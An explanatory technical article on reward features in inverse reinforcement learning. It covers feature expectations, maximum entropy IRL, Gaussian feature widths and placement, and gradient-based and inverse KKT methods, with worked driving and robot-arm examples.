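# Designing reward features for inverse reinforcement learning

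## What are reward features, and why does inverse reinforcement learning need them?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations, which are recordings of the states an expert passed through and the actions the expert took. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, with higher numbers for better situations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL works backwards from behaviour to reward, and control theorists call the same problem inverse optimal control. Most IRL methods describe the unknown reward using reward features, which are functions that turn a state, or a state and an action, into a number. The methods then learn how much each feature contributes to the reward, rather than searching over every conceivable reward.

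*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses a simple motorway simulator that is an example of a Markov decision process. The state is the car's position across the road together with the positions of the cars around it. The five actions are steering into one of three lanes and driving off the road on the left or the right. The car always travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, so sometimes the only way to avoid a collision is to leave the road. The dynamics give the probability of each next state for a given state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is less than 1.

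Abbeel and Ng knew how to drive but doubted that they could write down a reward for driving well, because they would have to specify exactly how to trade off following distance, speed, lane choice and many other factors. It is easier to demonstrate good driving. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) define the inverse problem as finding the reward that best explains a set of demonstrations, given every part of the decision process except the reward. One could also copy the expert's actions directly, but traffic is different on every drive. Arora and Doshi add that a slight change in the dynamics can make a copied policy useless, while the reward behind it still applies.

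### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

The demonstrations do not settle the answer. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and found it large. Their condition for a finite set of states, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) sets out for general readers, is short. Label the expert's action in every state a1, let R be the list of rewards by state, and let P_a be the table of transition probabilities under action a. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

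(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

The product (I − γP_a1)⁻¹R is the list of state values under the expert's policy, so the inequality requires that the expert's action lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would. Now let the reward be the same constant c everywhere. Every state then has the value c/(1 − γ), no action leads anywhere better than another, and the left side is zero. The condition holds for the careful driver and equally for one who rams every car in sight. (In a task that can end early, a constant reward per step does favour longer or shorter trajectories, and only the all-zero reward remains an explanation of everything.)

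Ruling out constant rewards still leaves many candidates. Multiplying a reward by any positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Two rewards may also agree wherever the expert drove and differ on roads the expert never saw. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call the set of rewards that fit the behaviour the feasible set. Its breadth matters most when someone plans with the learned reward in a new environment. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this identification problem as one shared with economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices. Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer small rewards that separate the expert's policy from its rivals by a wide margin, which is a sensible tie-break, though one the analyst chooses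 rather than infers from the data.

### Linear rewards and feature expectations

A linear reward is a weighted sum of features,

r(s) = w1 f1(s) + w2 f2(s) + ... + wk fk(s),

or w·f(s) for short, in which the designer fixes the features and the method learns only the weights. The features may depend on actions as well. Abbeel and Ng gave their car fifteen: five that mark its position (three lanes and two verges), and ten that mark the distance to the nearest car in its lane, rounded to whole car lengths.

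The feature expectations of a policy π, written μ(π), are the expected totals of each feature along the trajectories that π produces, here with the usual discounting. Because the weights do not change from step to step, they come out of the sum:

value of π = E[Σ γ^t w·f(s_t)] = w·E[Σ γ^t f(s_t)] = w·μ(π).

Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same expected reward under any weights. An imitator that matches the expert's feature expectations does as well as the expert under the expert's reward function, without having to learn that function. If the match is only approximate and the weight vector has length at most 1, their expected rewards differ by at most the distance between their feature expectation vectors.

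Abbeel and Ng built an algorithm on this fact. It picks the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It adds that policy to the ones already found and repeats until the margin is negligible. The number of demonstrations sufficient for their guarantee grows roughly as k log k, where k is the number of features, and does not depend on the number of states. They tested the algorithm on several driving styles, each from a two-minute demonstration. In the rows below, the five position entries sum to one, so they can be read as shares of driving time.

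| Style | Quantity | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Demonstrated | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1325 | 0.2033 | 0.5983 | 0.0658 |
| | Learned policy | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0904 | 0.2287 | 0.6041 | 0.0764 |
| | Weight | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty | Demonstrated | 0.1167 | 0.0000 | 0.0633 | 0.4667 | 0.4700 | 0.0000 |
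| | Learned policy | 0.1332 | 0.0000 | 0.1045 | 0.3196 | 0.5759 | 0.0000 |
| | Weight | 0.2340 | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |

The weight on collisions is negative for the driver who avoided cars and positive for the one who aimed at them. The imitator of the nice driver matches its model more closely than the imitator of the nasty driver, which spends noticeably less time in the middle lane than the driver it copies. Abbeel and Ng say only that the weights make intuitive sense, since their theory guarantees the policy's performance but does not cover recovering the true reward.

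### The maximum entropy model

Matching feature expectations leaves its own ambiguity, because many policies, and many mixtures of policies, can have the same expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved it with a probability model. Among all distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated feature totals, they chose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preference beyond what the matching requires. Write F(τ) for the feature totals along a trajectory τ. When the dynamics are deterministic, the chosen distribution is

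P(τ) = exp(w·F(τ)) / Z(w).

A trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its total reward, and trajectories with equal reward are equally likely. The denominator Z(w), the partition function, is the sum of exp(w·F(τ)) over all possible trajectories. It makes the probabilities add up to one, so the probability of the demonstrations also depends on the trajectories the expert could have taken but didn't. Raising a feature's weight raises the score of every trajectory that has the feature, so it makes the demonstrations more likely only if they have more of the feature than the probability-weighted average over all trajectories.

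Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of a demonstration is w·F̃ − log Z(w), where F̃ is the average of the demonstrated feature totals. The derivative of log Z(w) with respect to a weight is the model's expected total for that feature, so the gradient is

demonstrated feature totals − expected feature totals.

Suppose an expert drives a car ten times, each time following one of three possible trajectories. We describe each trajectory by the seconds the car spends in the right lane and its number of near misses.

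| Trajectory | Right-lane seconds | Near misses | Times driven | Probability at zero weights | Probability after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0.333 | 0.70 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.20 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.10 |

The demonstrated totals average 2.6 right-lane seconds and 0.1 near misses. At zero weights every exponential equals 1, Z is 3, and the expected totals are 2.33 and 0.33. The gradient is (+0.27, −0.23), so the first step raises the weight on the right lane and lowers the weight on near misses. Repeated steps end at weights of about 0.63 and −1.95, where the expected and demonstrated totals agree and the gradient is zero. The all-zero reward, which explained any behaviour under the optimality condition, now predicts that the three trajectories are equally common, which does not match the data. The size of the weights now matters too, since doubling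 them all would raise the probability the model assigns to A.

Some ambiguity remains even here. If all trajectories have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step multiplies each exponential and Z by the same factor, which cancels. In the motorway task, one of the five position features is always 1 and the rest are 0, so adding the same amount to all five weights adds a constant to the reward, and no number of demonstrations can reveal the change. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows more generally that, in entropy-based IRL, two weight vectors produce the same distribution over trajectories exactly when they differ along a direction in which the fitting loss has no curvature.

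The partition function also accounts for most of the computation. A driver who chooses among five actions ten times a second has nearly ten million possible action sequences in the first second. For a finite set of states, Ziebart and colleagues used an algorithm that avoids listing every sequence. It works backwards from the possible end states, accumulating the exponentiated reward that each action leads to, and converts these sums into action probabilities. It then works forwards to find the expected number of visits to each state under the model, and multiplies these by the features to get the expected feature totals. When transitions are random, they multiply each trajectory's probability by its transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. With continuous states, the sum becomes an integral over trajectories, which can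 rarely be solved exactly. One workaround uses derivatives of the features with respect to states and actions.

### What the choice of features settles

Features limit which rewards a method can express. Abbeel and Ng note that a linear reward can represent any reward if every state-action pair has its own feature, but then a demonstration in one state gives no information about the reward in others. In one experiment, they divided a grid of 16,384 cells into 64 square blocks, with one feature per block. Their method came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied actions, and it needed fewer still when they supplied only the features for blocks that carried reward. With a short list of features, however, the true reward may not be a linear combination of them. In that case, the loss in performance grows at most in proportion to the largest error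 that the best linear fit makes at any state. The reward has to be linear only in the weights, so the features themselves can be nonlinear. For example, a designer who thinks drivers dislike deviating from 25 metres per second in either direction can use the squared deviation as a feature.

Features also determine what counts as a match. For example, a fourth trajectory, D, might have the same right-lane time as A and no near misses but include a violent swerve. No feature records swerving, so A and D have the same totals and therefore the same probability, whatever the weights. If D is added to the three trajectories above, the fitted model gives A and D a probability of 0.35 each. It then predicts a swerve on about one drive in three, although the expert never swerved, and still matches both demonstrated totals exactly. Adding a feature for sideways acceleration would help, whereas more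 demonstrations would leave A and D with the same totals.

Finally, features let a learned reward apply to states that no demonstration visited, since a linear reward can be computed wherever its features can. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as more than 300,000 segments and learned the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers with 22 features, which covered road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. A street that no taxi used still has a speed and a number of lanes, so the model can assign it a reward. On 7,403 withheld trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 per cent for the predicted fastest route. Such transfer depends on the features varying separately in the demonstrations. If every recorded exit is on the right, "in the right lane" and "in the lane nearest the exit"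 always have the same value, so any division of weight between them fits the demonstrations equally well, but different divisions give different rewards at an exit on the left.

Researchers still routinely assume that reward is linear in the features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do so for their main statistical results, and allow the features to be either hand-designed terms or representations from a pretrained model. The assumption gives them a convex fitting problem and a squared weight error, measured by the curvature of the loss, that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) makes the same assumption for very large populations of interacting agents. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses it to state the IRL problem as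 one of matching feature totals, as does *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) fit weights to people's choices between pairs of trajectories instead of to demonstrations. They defend linearity on grounds of computation and ease of interpretation, and leave any nonlinearity to the features. Much of the modelling therefore still happens before any weight is learned, and the assumption's wide use is not evidence that real preferences are linear in some convenient list of measurements.

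### Indicator features and smooth features

All fifteen of Abbeel and Ng's driving features are indicator features, which equal 1 inside some region and 0 outside it. Audiffren, Valko and colleagues point out in a 2015 conference paper, *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that the undiscounted total of an indicator is the number of visits to its region, which makes it easy to interpret. Indicators suit yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a collision occurs.

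Binary features suit distances less well. A feature that is 1 when the gap to the car ahead is under 10 metres, and 0 otherwise, has the same value at 2 metres as at 9.9, so the reward treats a dangerous gap and a tolerable one alike. The reward then jumps between 9.9 and 10.1 metres, a difference no driver could notice. Dividing the distance into many narrow bins, as Abbeel and Ng did, reduces the first problem, but each bin then has its own weight, and the method learns nothing about one bin from its neighbours. A smooth feature changes gradually. For example, the function 1/(1 + exp((d − 10)/2)), where d is the gap in metres, is 0.98 at 2 metres, 0.51 at 9.9, 0.49 at 10.1 and under 0.01 at 20. Gaussian features, which are bell-shaped and fade with distance from a chosen centre, are also smooth.

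The maximum entropy gradient does not require smooth features. It is taken with respect to the weights, and the derivative of w·F(τ) with respect to a weight is the total of the corresponding feature, which exists even if the feature jumps. Features need to be smooth when a method differentiates the reward with respect to states or actions, such as the car's lateral position or how hard it brakes. An indicator has zero derivative everywhere except at the edge of its region, where the derivative does not exist.

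## How are Gaussian features built, and what do their centres and widths decide?

A Gaussian feature measures how close a state is to a chosen point. For a state x, a centre c and a width s, its value is

f(x) = exp(−|x − c|² / (2s²)),

where |x − c| is the distance from the state to the centre. The value is 1 at the centre, 0.61 one width away and 0.14 two widths away. It never quite reaches zero, and it has no edge at which it jumps. Many designers write the exponent as −k|x − c|² instead. The constant k then equals 1/(2s²), so a large k means a narrow bump.

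In a weighted sum of such bumps, positive weights make hills in the reward and negative weights make pits. Suppose the state is a car's position across the road, and a pothole lies 2 metres to the right of the lane centre. A designer gives the lane centre a bump with weight 2 and the pothole a bump with weight −1, both with a width of 1 metre. The reward is then 1.86 at the lane centre, 0.61 halfway to the pothole and −0.73 at the pothole. It peaks about 11 centimetres to the left of the lane centre, because the pit still slopes down towards the pothole there. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, gave two of their simulated tasks a true reward of this kind, with a Gaussian peak in the middle and four pits around it.

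### Ng and Russell's experiments

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell represented the reward as a linear combination of features, because a table cannot list the reward of every state in an infinite state space. They used Gaussian features in one of their tests, the mountain car task, in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public re-implementation by Shaz-5, the state is the car's position and velocity, and the true reward is −1 per step until the car arrives. The fitted reward was a weighted sum of 26 Gaussians over position alone, and it captured the structure of the true reward. Positions run from −1.2 to 0.6 in *IRL Experiment on Mountain Car*, another re-implementation, so 26 evenly spaced centres that include both ends are 0.072 apart. Ignoring velocity did no harm in this task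 because the true reward does not depend on it. Covering velocity at the same resolution would have taken 26 × 26 = 676 Gaussians.

Another test used a continuous grid world, a unit square in which each action moves the agent 0.2 in the intended direction, plus some noise. The true reward is 1 inside the corner square from 0.8 to 1 on both axes and 0 elsewhere. Shaz-5 reports that two-dimensional Gaussians produced reasonable solutions here too. A finite sum of Gaussians can only approximate the jump from 0 to 1 with a steep slope. For example, a single Gaussian of width 0.05 falls from 0.88 to 0.14 over a distance of 0.075. That slope probably changes few decisions for an agent whose steps are nearly three times as long.

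The jump caused no difficulty for the algorithm either, because Ng and Russell's method never differentiates a feature with respect to the state. It uses only each policy's feature expectations, which here are the discounted totals of the bumps. A linear program, which optimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, then picks weights that favour the expert's policy over other policies. The method would work equally well with indicators.

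### Slope and curvature of one bump

Other methods do need derivatives with respect to the state, and a Gaussian has simple ones. Differentiating the exponent with respect to the coordinate x_i gives −(x_i − c_i)/s², and the chain rule multiplies this by the value of the bump. The gradient is therefore

∇f = −f(x) (x − c)/s²,

which always points towards the centre. Differentiating again with the product rule gives the Hessian,

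H = f(x) [(x − c)(x − c)ᵀ/s⁴ − I/s²],

where I is the identity matrix. Along the line to the centre, at distance d, the curvature is f(x)(d² − s²)/s⁴. In every direction at right angles to that line it is −f(x)/s². For a bump of width 1, the numbers are as follows.

| Distance from centre | Value | Slope, moving away | Curvature along the line to the centre | Curvature across that line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
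| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.607 | −0.607 | 0 | −0.607 |
| 3 | 0.0111 | −0.0333 | +0.0889 | −0.0111 |
| 5 | 0.0000037 | −0.000019 | +0.000089 | −0.0000037 |

Within one width of the centre, the bump curves downwards in every direction, like a dome. At one width, the slope is steepest and the curvature along the line to the centre is zero. Farther out, the surface curves upwards along that line but still curves downwards at right angles to it. A negative weight reverses these signs. For a bump of width s, the steepest slope is 0.607/s and the curvature at the centre is −1/s², so halving the width doubles the steepest slope and quadruples the curvature at the centre.

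Five widths from the centre, a Gaussian's slope is about one thirty-thousandth of its maximum. A method that uses only derivatives gets almost no information about the bump from a state that far away, and a planner that follows the slope is barely steered towards it. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025) gives its simulated vehicles a hand-written reward with a Gaussian around a target speed, and sets the width by judgement. If the target were 30 metres per second and the width 3, a car travelling at 15 would gain almost no reward by speeding up slightly. The slope of the squared deviation from the target speed, by contrast, grows with the deviation. The square is therefore usually the better feature for a preference that holds at any distance, such as keeping to a speed, while a Gaussian suits a concern that stops mattering farther away.

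### Narrow bumps and wide bumps

The width determines how far a demonstration's influence spreads. Lecture slides from the University of Alberta illustrate this with circular indicator features in a plane, where the shape of the circles determines how widely the learner generalises. With narrow Gaussians, a demonstration affects only the weights of Gaussians close to the states it visited. The data leave the other weights undetermined, and a method that favours small weights sets them near zero. This can be harmful, because a planner will choose an unexplored region with zero reward over a familiar one with a slightly negative reward. Wide Gaussians extend what the expert did in one place to its surroundings, but they blur details smaller than their width.

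The blur can quickly start to matter between neighbouring lanes. Suppose the lane centres are 4 metres apart, and each has a bump with weight 1.

| Width of each bump (metres) | Reward at each lane centre | Reward on the marking between the lanes | Where the reward peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.0007 | At the lane centres |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.27 | At the lane centres |
| 1.89 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 0.9 metres from each centre, towards the marking |
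| 3.0 | 1.41 | 1.60 | On the marking |

With a width of half a metre, a car on the marking gets almost no reward and almost no slope to guide it into either lane. At 3 metres, the two bumps merge and the reward is highest on the marking. Adjusting the weights cannot separate them, because two bumps of equal width form a single peak when their centres are less than two widths apart. The width in the third row is realistic. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, settled on k = 0.14 for their lane-keeping feature, which corresponds to a width of 1.89 metres. Adding up bumps of that width would put the highest reward almost a metre off centre. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) uses only the distance to the nearest lane centre, which keeps each peak at its lane centre but puts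 a kink in the reward halfway between lanes, where the nearest centre changes.

When many bumps cover a region evenly, the ratio of width to spacing matters more than either number alone. In a long row of bumps with equal weights, the reward dips between centres by 73 per cent if the width is a quarter of the spacing, and by 3 per cent if it is half. If the width equals the spacing, the dip is too small to notice. But if the width is twice the spacing, neighbouring bumps are nearly the same function, and their cosine similarity, a standard measure of overlap, is 0.94. Raising one weight and lowering its neighbour then hardly changes the reward, so the demonstrations provide little evidence about how to divide the weight between them. A reasonable starting width is between half the spacing and the full spacing.

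The widths are hard to learn along with the weights. If the widths or centres can vary too, the reward is no longer linear in the parameters being fitted, and the maximum entropy fit is no longer convex. Designers therefore tend to fix the widths in advance or search over a short list. Siebinga and colleagues tried 36 combinations of three constants on their first 15 demonstrations. For each combination, they learned the weights and counted how often the resulting simulated driver changed lane or followed the car ahead, instead of crashing or leaving the road. Two combinations tied for best, which suggests that 15 demonstrations were too few to determine the widths precisely.

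### Growth with the number of dimensions

A regular grid of bumps becomes unusable as the state gains dimensions. Even a coarse grid, with five centres per dimension, needs 25 bumps in two dimensions, 625 in four and 390,625 in eight. In Levine and Koltun's experiments with simulated robot arms, each link has an angle and a velocity, so an arm with two links has a four-dimensional state and an arm with four links has an eight-dimensional state.

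A larger grid requires more computation and also makes the weights harder to learn. The demonstrations must determine a weight for every bump, but each demonstration is a single curve through the state space, however many dimensions that space has. As the grid grows, the curve passes near a smaller share of the centres. Wider bumps would let each demonstration inform more weights, but the reward would lose the detail the grid was meant to provide.

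Using separate grids for separate parts of the state reduces the number of Gaussians needed. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021), a study of ordinary reinforcement learning, uses a 10 × 10 grid of Gaussians for a vehicle's position and another 20 for its orientation, a total of 120. A joint grid at the same resolution would need 2,000. However, a linear reward on the 120 Gaussians is a function of position plus a function of orientation, so it cannot favour facing north in one place and south in another.

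Another option is to give up the regular grid. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) writes the reward as a weighted sum of kernels, functions that score how similar two points are, each with its own centre. A Gaussian is one such kernel. If the centres are points that the demonstrations visited, as in the Gaussian process rewards that Levine and Koltun also tried, the number of centres depends on the amount of data, not the number of dimensions. In a traffic game where drivers prefer the main road when it is clear and the alternative when it is congested, the kernel reward reduced the error in the recovered policy more than tenfold compared with a linear reward of similar size. The game has only four congestion levels and two routes, so this result is about the reward's flexibility and doesn't test the method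 in high dimensions.

### Placing bumps on a low-dimensional quantity

The most common remedy is to define the Gaussians over a few quantities computed from the full state, because people often care about only a few. For the robot arms, Levine and Koltun placed 25 evenly spaced Gaussians over the hand's position in the plane and added the squared action as one more feature. Arms with two links and four links therefore have the same 26 features, and the learned reward did not get appreciably worse as they added links.

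The features remain smooth functions of the full state. Because the joint angles determine the hand's position, the chain rule gives a bump's gradient over the angles as Jᵀ times its gradient over hand positions, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the hand's position with respect to the angles. The state space keeps all its dimensions, but the reward does not vary along some of them.

Gaussian features built on a low-dimensional quantity cannot express a preference about anything that quantity leaves out. A two-link arm can usually reach the same point with its elbow bent to either side, and the 25 bumps have the same values in both postures. If the expert always keeps the elbow away from a wall, these features cannot represent that preference, just as the driving features in the earlier example could not represent a swerve. To choose the quantity, the designer therefore has to know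 beforehand what the expert cares about, as Levine and Koltun did because they had written the true reward themselves.

### Attaching bumps to objects

In traffic, a fixed grid would have to cover the position of every nearby car as well as the driver's own, and the weights learned on it would not help on the next stretch of road. Designers instead centre the bump on an object, so that it moves with the object. If x is the driver's position and o is another car's, the feature exp(−|x − o|²/(2s²)) depends only on where the driver is relative to that car, so the same weight applies anywhere on the road. Summing the bumps for all the cars into a single feature lets that weight apply to any number of cars. Levine and Koltun used several bumps per car, covering its front, back and sides, so that the learned reward could distinguish a driver who cuts in ahead of others from one who follows close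 behind.

Siebinga and colleagues took their collision feature from the driver model of Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. The feature is a two-dimensional Gaussian centred on the other car, with separate widths along and across the road. They considered widths of 5 to 20 metres along the road and 1.4 to 2.2 metres across it. The 1.4-metre width follows from the size of the lanes and cars. At that width, about 95 per cent of the Gaussian's sideways influence falls within 2.8 metres of the other car's centre, and a car 2 metres wide in a lane 4 metres wide has to cross the lane marking to get that close. A car in the middle of the next lane gets 1.7 per cent of the feature's maximum at a width of 1.4 metres, but 19 per cent at 2.2 metres, which would penalise ordinary overtaking.

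With the widths fixed, Siebinga and colleagues learned a separate set of weights from each of 5,581 leftward lane changes that drones had filmed on German motorways. The procedure converged for 3,279 lane changes. The researchers then used each set of weights to simulate a driver in the original situation, with perfect knowledge of how the other cars would move. Only 40.2 per cent of the simulated drivers changed lane as the human had, while 26.7 per cent collided, 18.1 per cent stayed behind the car in front and 15.0 per cent left the road.

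These figures are poor, but they do not isolate the effect of the Gaussian features, because the model had only four features and planned only a fifth of a second ahead. The shape of the collision bump may have contributed. A car directly behind another is on the bump's long axis, where the sideways slope is zero, so steering slightly to one side barely increases its reward. A planner that looked several seconds ahead could still find the free lane, but one that can move the car only a few centimetres sideways within its horizon gains little reward by starting to change lanes. Siebinga and colleagues did not test this explanation.

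Features tied to objects need not be Gaussian. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, attach a quadratic cost to each obstacle and set it to exactly zero beyond a chosen margin. They prefer such explicit features to a neural network because standard control software can use them directly and people can interpret the weights. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a museum visitor's state by the visitor's two coordinates and distances to 13 exhibits. In the simpler version of their method, the reward is minus half the squared distance between these 15 numbers and a point learned from the data, which is the exponent of a Gaussian of width 1 centred on that point.

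Rusu and colleagues also use a benchmark whose reward separate bumps cannot represent. On a grid of coloured objects, the true reward is +1 near both, say, a red and a blue object, −1 near a red one alone, and 0 elsewhere. A reward that adds separate contributions for red and blue must give red −1 and blue 0, so it gives −1 near both instead of +1. Multiplying a red bump by a blue bump gives a feature that is large only near both. A weight of −1 on the red bump and +2 on the product then reproduces the reward, up to the smoothing. But the number of products grows quickly, as the number of points in a grid does, and 13 exhibits form 78 pairs and 286 triples. Rusu and colleagues avoid listing them by measuring distance in a curved space, where the effect of one exhibit's distance depends on the others. In a test on four held-out visits, this version, with 15 parameters, predicted visitors'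 paths better than a neural network with 1,601.

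## Why do some methods differentiate features with respect to states and actions?

Papers on IRL use the word "gradient" for three different calculations. Only one of them needs smooth features.

| Derivative of | With respect to | Where it exists | Needs smooth features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward | The weights | Everywhere, for a linear reward | No |
| The best attainable reward, and the policy that attains it | The weights | Almost everywhere | No |
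| The features | States and actions | Only where the features are smooth | Yes |

### Derivatives of the reward in the weights

The maximum entropy gradient is taken in the weights, so it works as well with indicators as with Gaussians.

Higher derivatives with respect to the weights are no harder to obtain. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the first three derivatives of the optimal value without differentiating any features, for a linear reward and an agent that also values some randomness in its actions. The second derivative is an average of squares over the optimal policy's trajectories, so the optimal value is convex in the weights.

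The reward does not have to be linear either. Rusu and colleagues use the same gradient for their distance-based rewards, but replace the feature totals with the derivative of a trajectory's reward with respect to the reward parameters.

### Derivatives of the optimal policy in the weights

Some methods compare policies instead of feature totals, so they depend on how the optimal policy changes with the weights, which can be abrupt. Suppose a driver chooses between a motorway worth w and a side road worth 1. The best attainable reward is the larger of w and 1, so its slope is 0 for w below 1 and 1 for w above 1, with a kink at w = 1. The optimal choice jumps from the side road to the motorway at w = 1 and is constant everywhere else, so a method that adjusts w in small steps cannot use the slope of that choice to decide which way to move.

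Neu and Szepesvári dealt with both problems in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012, first published in 2007). They minimised the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities, giving more weight to states the expert visited often. To avoid the jump, they made the learner choose each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*), where Q* is the best discounted reward obtainable after taking that action and β sets how strongly the learner prefers better actions. With β = 2, raising w from 1.2 to 1.3 raises the probability that the driver takes the motorway from 0.60 to 0.65.

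The kinks remain, because Q* assumes the best choice at every later junction. Neu and Szepesvári proved that they do little harm. If the reward changes by at most R per unit change in the weights, Q* changes by at most R/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A function with such a limit on its steepness has a derivative everywhere except on a set of measure zero, so weights picked at random almost never land on a kink. Elsewhere, the derivative φ of Q* solves

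φ(x, a) = f(x, a) + γ Σ P(y | x, a) φ(y, b*),

where the sum runs over next states y, and b* is the best action in y. This is the equation for feature expectations. A slight change in the weights leaves the best actions as they were, so Q* changes only through the features that those actions collect. At a kink, two actions tie, and the feature expectations of either one give a subgradient, which is the slope of a line that touches the function from below. For the driver at w = 1, any slope from 0 to 1 qualifies.

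Many weight vectors also lead to nearly the same policy, which can make ordinary gradient steps far too small or too large. Neu and Szepesvári therefore used natural gradients, which measure the length of a step by how much it changes the policy. They tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid with five random features and ten demonstrations of 100 steps each. The table gives the average squared error in the action probabilities, with results for Abbeel and Ng's margin-based algorithm in the last column.

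| Features given to the learner | Natural gradient | Plain gradient | Abbeel and Ng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that generated the true reward | 0.0051 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| Random linear mixtures of them | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
| The originals plus heavy noise | 0.0163 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

Plain gradients did best with the right features, and natural gradients did much better with distorted ones. The worlds were tiny and artificial, but the second row reflects a practical problem. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm stops when the learner's feature expectations are close to the expert's, and "close" depends on the units. An error of 0.005 in the distance to the next car is trivial if the distance is in metres but dangerous if it is in kilometres. Designers who use a matching method should therefore put their features on comparable scales first.

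Choosing actions by Q* can give equally good routes different probabilities, which Ziebart and colleagues illustrated with three routes. If two of the routes share their first road, a driver who chooses evenly at each junction takes the third route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. On the Pittsburgh taxi data, the two approaches differed in accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points.

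Neu and Szepesvári's method also has to solve the whole decision process after every change of weights. They suggested updating the policy and the reward side by side instead, and Zeng and colleagues published such an algorithm in 2022. In *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026) calculate how the optimised policy responds to the reward. Their formula contains the inverse Hessian of the policy's training loss with respect to the policy's own parameters. For a policy with 10,000 parameters, the Hessian has 100 million entries. They prove that, if the policy is exactly optimal and flexible enough, this matrix is proportional to one they can estimate from sampled trajectories and store in compressed form. On two standard control problems, their method produced policies competitive with those from Zeng and colleagues' algorithm.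 The method still differentiates the reward only with respect to the reward's own parameters, so indicator features would cause no difficulty.

### Derivatives of the features in states and actions

A different approach starts from what it means for the demonstrated actions to be optimal. If no small change to any action would improve the total reward, the slope of the total reward is zero with respect to every action. For a linear reward, that slope is a weighted sum of the slopes of the feature totals. Write F_k for the total of feature k along the trajectory. Then

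w1 ∂F1/∂u + w2 ∂F2/∂u + ... = 0

for every action u. Anyone who can differentiate the features at the demonstration can fill in the slopes and solve for the weights, without planning a single trajectory. All-zero weights also solve the equations, so the analyst has to fix the scale, for example by setting the weight on effort to 1.

Control theorists call this the inverse KKT method, after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for a constrained optimum. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025) assume that the features, dynamics and constraints are twice continuously differentiable, and set up the conditions as a linear regression. Real demonstrations contain noise, so researchers usually minimize the slopes in the least-squares sense.

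Constraints matter because the slope need not be zero at a limit. A driver who holds the car at a speed limit of 130 kilometres per hour might gain by going faster, and a method that ignored the limit would infer a preference for exactly 130. The inverse KKT method adds an unknown for how strongly each limit restrains the behaviour, and sets it to zero whenever the recorded state is off the limit. With measurement noise, the recorded speed is almost never exactly 130, so the method ends up ignoring the limit. Rickenbach and colleagues replace the limit with a penalty for exceeding it. In three simulated systems, this gave better estimates from noisy demonstrations than the traditional relaxations.

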